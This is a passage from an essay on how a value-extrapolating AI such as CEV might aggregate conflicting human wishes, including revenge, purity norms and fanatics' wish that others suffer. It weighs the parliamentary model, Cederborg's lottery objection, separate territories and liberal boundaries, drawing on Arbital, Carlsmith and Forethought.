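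Delegates can use most of their influence on the issue they care about most. Arbital's example is a small group of people who strongly oppose hurting animals. Most other people would gain little from hurting animals, so this group should be able to prevent it. Tomas's delegate could give up his say on everything else in return for votes against the neighbour. The neighbour's delegate would offer just as much for votes to save the neighbour, so the result would depend on the other delegates.

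In Bostrom's model, the delegates must act as if a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, though the option with the most votes actually wins. Without this pretence, a group with 51% of the votes could ignore the rest. If its delegates believe they have a 49% chance of losing, they have a reason to compromise.

The parliamentary model was never complete. In a comment quoted in the online post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom says that delegates shouldn't blackmail each other but that he has no full account of what this rules out. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) developed the idea further.

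Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals we should give to an AI, found that the imaginary lottery gives enormous power to people who want others to suffer. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in 2023 and added a note about it to Arbital's entry. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. The other 99% rate that hell at −100, their own best future at +1, and a future with nothing in it at 0. If a lottery picked one person to decide everything, its expected value for the 99% would be:

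0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the delegates of the 99% would accept any deal they rated at 0 or above, including one that gave the 1% the entire future in return for not creating the hell.

Even fewer people could have the same power if they wanted something worse. If a fraction *p* of people want the hell, the lottery is worse than nothing for the others once the hell is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as their best future is good. That threshold is 4 times if one person in five wants the hell, 99 times if one in a hundred does, and 999,999 times if one in a million does. Cederborg thinks a tiny number of fanatics would be enough, because a clever AI could always think of something worse to do to people.

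In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg describes fanatics who think that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment, but who would accept a milder one if it were certain. We can add numbers to show why the heretics would agree. Suppose the fanatics are 1% of the population, and they rate the worst punishment at 100, the milder one at 10 and no punishment at 0. Holding out gives them a 1% chance of the worst punishment, which has an expected value of 1, so they prefer a certain 10. Suppose the heretics rate the worst punishment at −1,000, the milder one at −5 and their own best future at +1. A 99% chance of that future and a 1% chance of the worst punishment is worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 to them, so they also prefer the milder punishment. Everyone's delegate votes for it, although 99% of people hate it and would have defeated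 any punishment in an ordinary majority vote.

A "milder" outcome can still be horrific. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates a quadrillion minds for each heretic to care about, then tortures them all for a quadrillion years. Bostrom's ban on blackmail might not help, because the fanatics want the punishment itself, not something they could get by threatening it. They would vote for the worst punishment even if nobody offered them a deal.

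This objection applies to people who want huge numbers of others to suffer terribly, such as those who would like unbelievers to burn forever. It hardly applies to Tomas. He is one person among about eight billion, so the chance of him winning would make the lottery worse than nothing for his neighbour only if the neighbour's death were about eight billion times as bad for the neighbour as his best future is good. An ordinary retributivist who wants murderers to spend ten years in prison would also have little leverage.

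Yudkowsky agreed that no such bargain should start from a lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, wasn't clever enough to build CEV. The delegates still need a default outcome in case they disagree. If the default is that the AI shuts down, the fanatics can no longer hope to win a lottery, but anyone who prefers no AI to a merciful one could refuse every deal. If the default is the status quo, people who are already powerful can hold out for more.

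Cederborg's own solution limits which wishes count. The AI ignores a wish about another person unless the wish shows concern for that person's well-being or that person approves of the AI considering it. Tomas's wish about his neighbour shows no concern for him and lacks his approval, so the AI would ignore it. It would also ignore most other wishes for retribution. An exception might be a wish to punish a murderer who agreed that he deserved to suffer, as Moore thinks we would if we had committed a terrible crime.

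Purity norms are harder to classify. Someone who wants to stop Julie and Mark may say that incest degrades them and that he wants to save them from it. If that counts as concern for their well-being, the rule admits much of what it was meant to exclude. The rule may also exclude too much, since the AI might ignore a wish to lock up a dangerous man because the wish is about him and not for his benefit. The AI could avoid this by treating the wish as being about his possible victims.

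### Separate territories

Tomas and his critics could also live apart. An AI could give each group its own territory, and a proposal called ELYSIUM would give each person a separate utopia. Living apart would suit the woman who keeps her religion's food laws and the priest who reserves certain vessels for a god. It might also suit adults who freely agreed to live by a code of honour and accept its risks.

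It wouldn't suit Tomas. If the neighbour moves to a territory of pacifists, Tomas can't punish him, and if the neighbour has to stay, he is stuck with the man who wants to kill him. The AI might offer Tomas a convincing imitation of the neighbour to punish instead. If he accepts, he probably wanted the experience of revenge, and he can have it without hurting anyone, as long as the imitation feels nothing. But if he objects that the real murderer is still free, no imitation will satisfy him, and making the copy conscious would only add another victim.

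If you oppose torture because of what it does to the victim, you also won't be satisfied when torturers move somewhere you never have to see them. A border wouldn't satisfy the poorer adults in Haidt and colleagues' study either, who usually judged harmless but offensive acts wrong everywhere. A commenter on Arbital's entry makes the broader point that many people care about what happens in the world as well as in their own lives. The commenter thinks these wishes about the world matter most from an altruistic point of view, and that they will almost always conflict because fulfilling any of them takes resources.

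Separation also needs somebody to guard the borders. A child born in a territory of avengers never agreed to its code, and a frightened member may want to leave. Someone has to decide when children can choose for themselves, whether their choice is free, and whether the territory has to let people leave. Tomas's uncles and their critics would disagree about all of this, so they would still be arguing about their values when they set the rules for leaving.

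### Extrapolating fewer people

The AI's builders could try to avoid these problems by extrapolating only people whose values they trust. In an online debate about CEV, one participant compared including everyone to washing a shirt with a dirty nappy and hoping for a very good detergent. The participant argued that the builders would lose nothing by leaving people out, since a small group would give either the same result as all of humanity or one the builders liked better.

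But anyone could use this argument. Tomas's uncles could use it to leave out pacifists, and each member of a small team of builders could use it to leave out the others. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Joe Carlsmith argues that if different values are a good enough reason to exclude people, the programmers may end up giving power only to themselves.

Yudkowsky thought that programmers were ordinary people who didn't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. Critics asked what he would say to someone called Dennis, who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. He replied that even a completely selfish critic should want the builders to ignore Dennis, because the critic can't get them to put his own name in Dennis's place. Arbital adds that if Alice asks others to support extrapolating only her, she has to explain why they should prefer her values to Bob's, and the others could just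 as well ask to be included themselves.

"Everyone" still has to be defined. Arbital would include all living humans, even young children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI, but not the dead, other mammals or any aliens. If these deserve consideration, the extrapolated humans can decide to give it to them, and extrapolated animals might want something horrible. But builders could use the same arguments to exclude strangers and extrapolate only themselves. Arbital defends its choice mainly on practical grounds, since living humans are an obvious group to agree on and can object if they are left out.

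Another commenter objects that people could propose many other groups with equal confidence. A rich person might want votes in proportion to current influence, and a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived. The choice of group could decide what happens to a disliked value. The dead outnumber the living by more than ten to one, and many of them lived in societies that expected families to avenge a killing. Extrapolation might change their minds, but if it didn't, including them could give revenge far more support.

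Arbital also suggests a way to include everyone with some protection against a terrible result, such as a world where most people are happy to hurt artificial minds. The AI would go through these steps:

1. It extrapolates everyone.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project and lets them accept or reject the first result, but not change it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any parts of people's extrapolated selves that would ignore others if they had unchecked power.
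4. The contributors vote again, and if they reject this result too, the AI shuts down.

One filter would ignore the wishes of people who would ignore everyone else's, since they can hardly complain about being treated the same way. But this filter is aimed at tyrants and might not remove retribution. Moore could consult others carefully and still conclude that murderers deserve to suffer. The contributors might also be retributivists and reject a merciful result.

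### Limits before bargains

Carlsmith thinks people with different values can live together if they respect certain boundaries, such as each person's body, home and property. He imagines a growing group of kind, law-abiding people who spend nearly all their money making paperclips and stacking them in their gardens. Other people may find this a sad waste, but in a liberal society they can't stop it. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for wishes about what other people do with what is properly theirs.

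Such boundaries don't protect everything that happens behind them. Nobody may torture a child, even in their own home, and other countries may sometimes intervene to stop a government from massacring its own people. In these cases, crossing one boundary prevents a worse violation of another.

Under these limits, a woman could keep her food laws but not impose them on her neighbours. The wish to punish Julie and Mark is a meddling preference, since they are consenting adults. Tomas may not kill his neighbour, but a liberal state can arrest and imprison the neighbour, who crossed a boundary first by shooting Tomas's brother. A retributivist can regard the sentence as deserved. Moore and Caruso could both accept these limits and still disagree about how long the sentence should be and whether it should aim to make him suffer.

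Carlsmith admits that these limits aren't neutral, because we need particular human values to draw the boundaries. A purist can ask why punching a man violates a boundary but defiling his temple's sacred river doesn't. One answer is that people who accept more reasons for using force will have to live with more force, or else make everyone share the same values. This gives even a purist some reason for tolerance, because other communities may find his own customs impure. The answer is less persuasive to a purist whose community is too powerful for others to coerce.

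People can also compromise by trading. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering in return, both think the world has improved. On a much larger scale, people with ordinary ideas of a good life could have the Milky Way while utilitarians had every other galaxy we can reach, and each group might get almost everything it wanted.

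Trade works best when people care about different things, or when one outcome can satisfy both sides. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. But two people who each want everyone to worship their own god have less to offer each other, even though their values look similar. Tomas and his neighbour have the same difficulty.

They may do better if Tomas also wants other things. Families in many feuding societies have accepted payment for a death. A public confession, a prison term and money for the dead man's children could give Tomas much of what he wants and leave the neighbour alive. But Tomas might find the money insulting, as if someone were trying to buy his brother.

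Forethought also points out that the timing of a bargain matters. While Tomas is poor, he might give up revenge in return for land and a safe future for his sons. If a powerful AI had already made everyone rich, his critics might have nothing left to offer that he wanted as much as revenge.

Paying people to give up harmful wishes also rewards threats. In another of Forethought's examples, Alice doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat them unless Bob, who does, gives her what she wants. If Tomas's critics paid him to spare his neighbour, other men might announce feuds to get paid. An AI that could read minds might catch pretenders, but men might also nurse real grudges because grudges had become valuable. Forethought warns that even if people used only a small share of the future's resources to carry out threats, the harm could outweigh most of the good. It also doubts that everyone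 would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

It therefore matters whether the limits are set before the bargaining. If Tomas starts with a right to kill his neighbour, or even a chance of getting one, his critics have to offer him something to give it up. If the law already forbids the killing, he can still ask for a confession and a fair trial, but he can't demand anything in return for leaving the neighbour alive. Cederborg's fanatics would also lose their power, because torturing the heretics would no longer be a possible outcome. The limits would have to bind majorities as well. Otherwise, as Forethought notes, a majority could ban something a minority values highly even if the majority cares little about it, and a purist majority could ban things it strongly objects to.

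None of this gives Tomas everything he wants. He may accept the confession, watch his neighbour go to prison and still believe that the man should have died. By then he has no false beliefs left to correct. If a judge overrules him to protect the neighbour, the judge should say so rather than tell Tomas that he never really wanted revenge.
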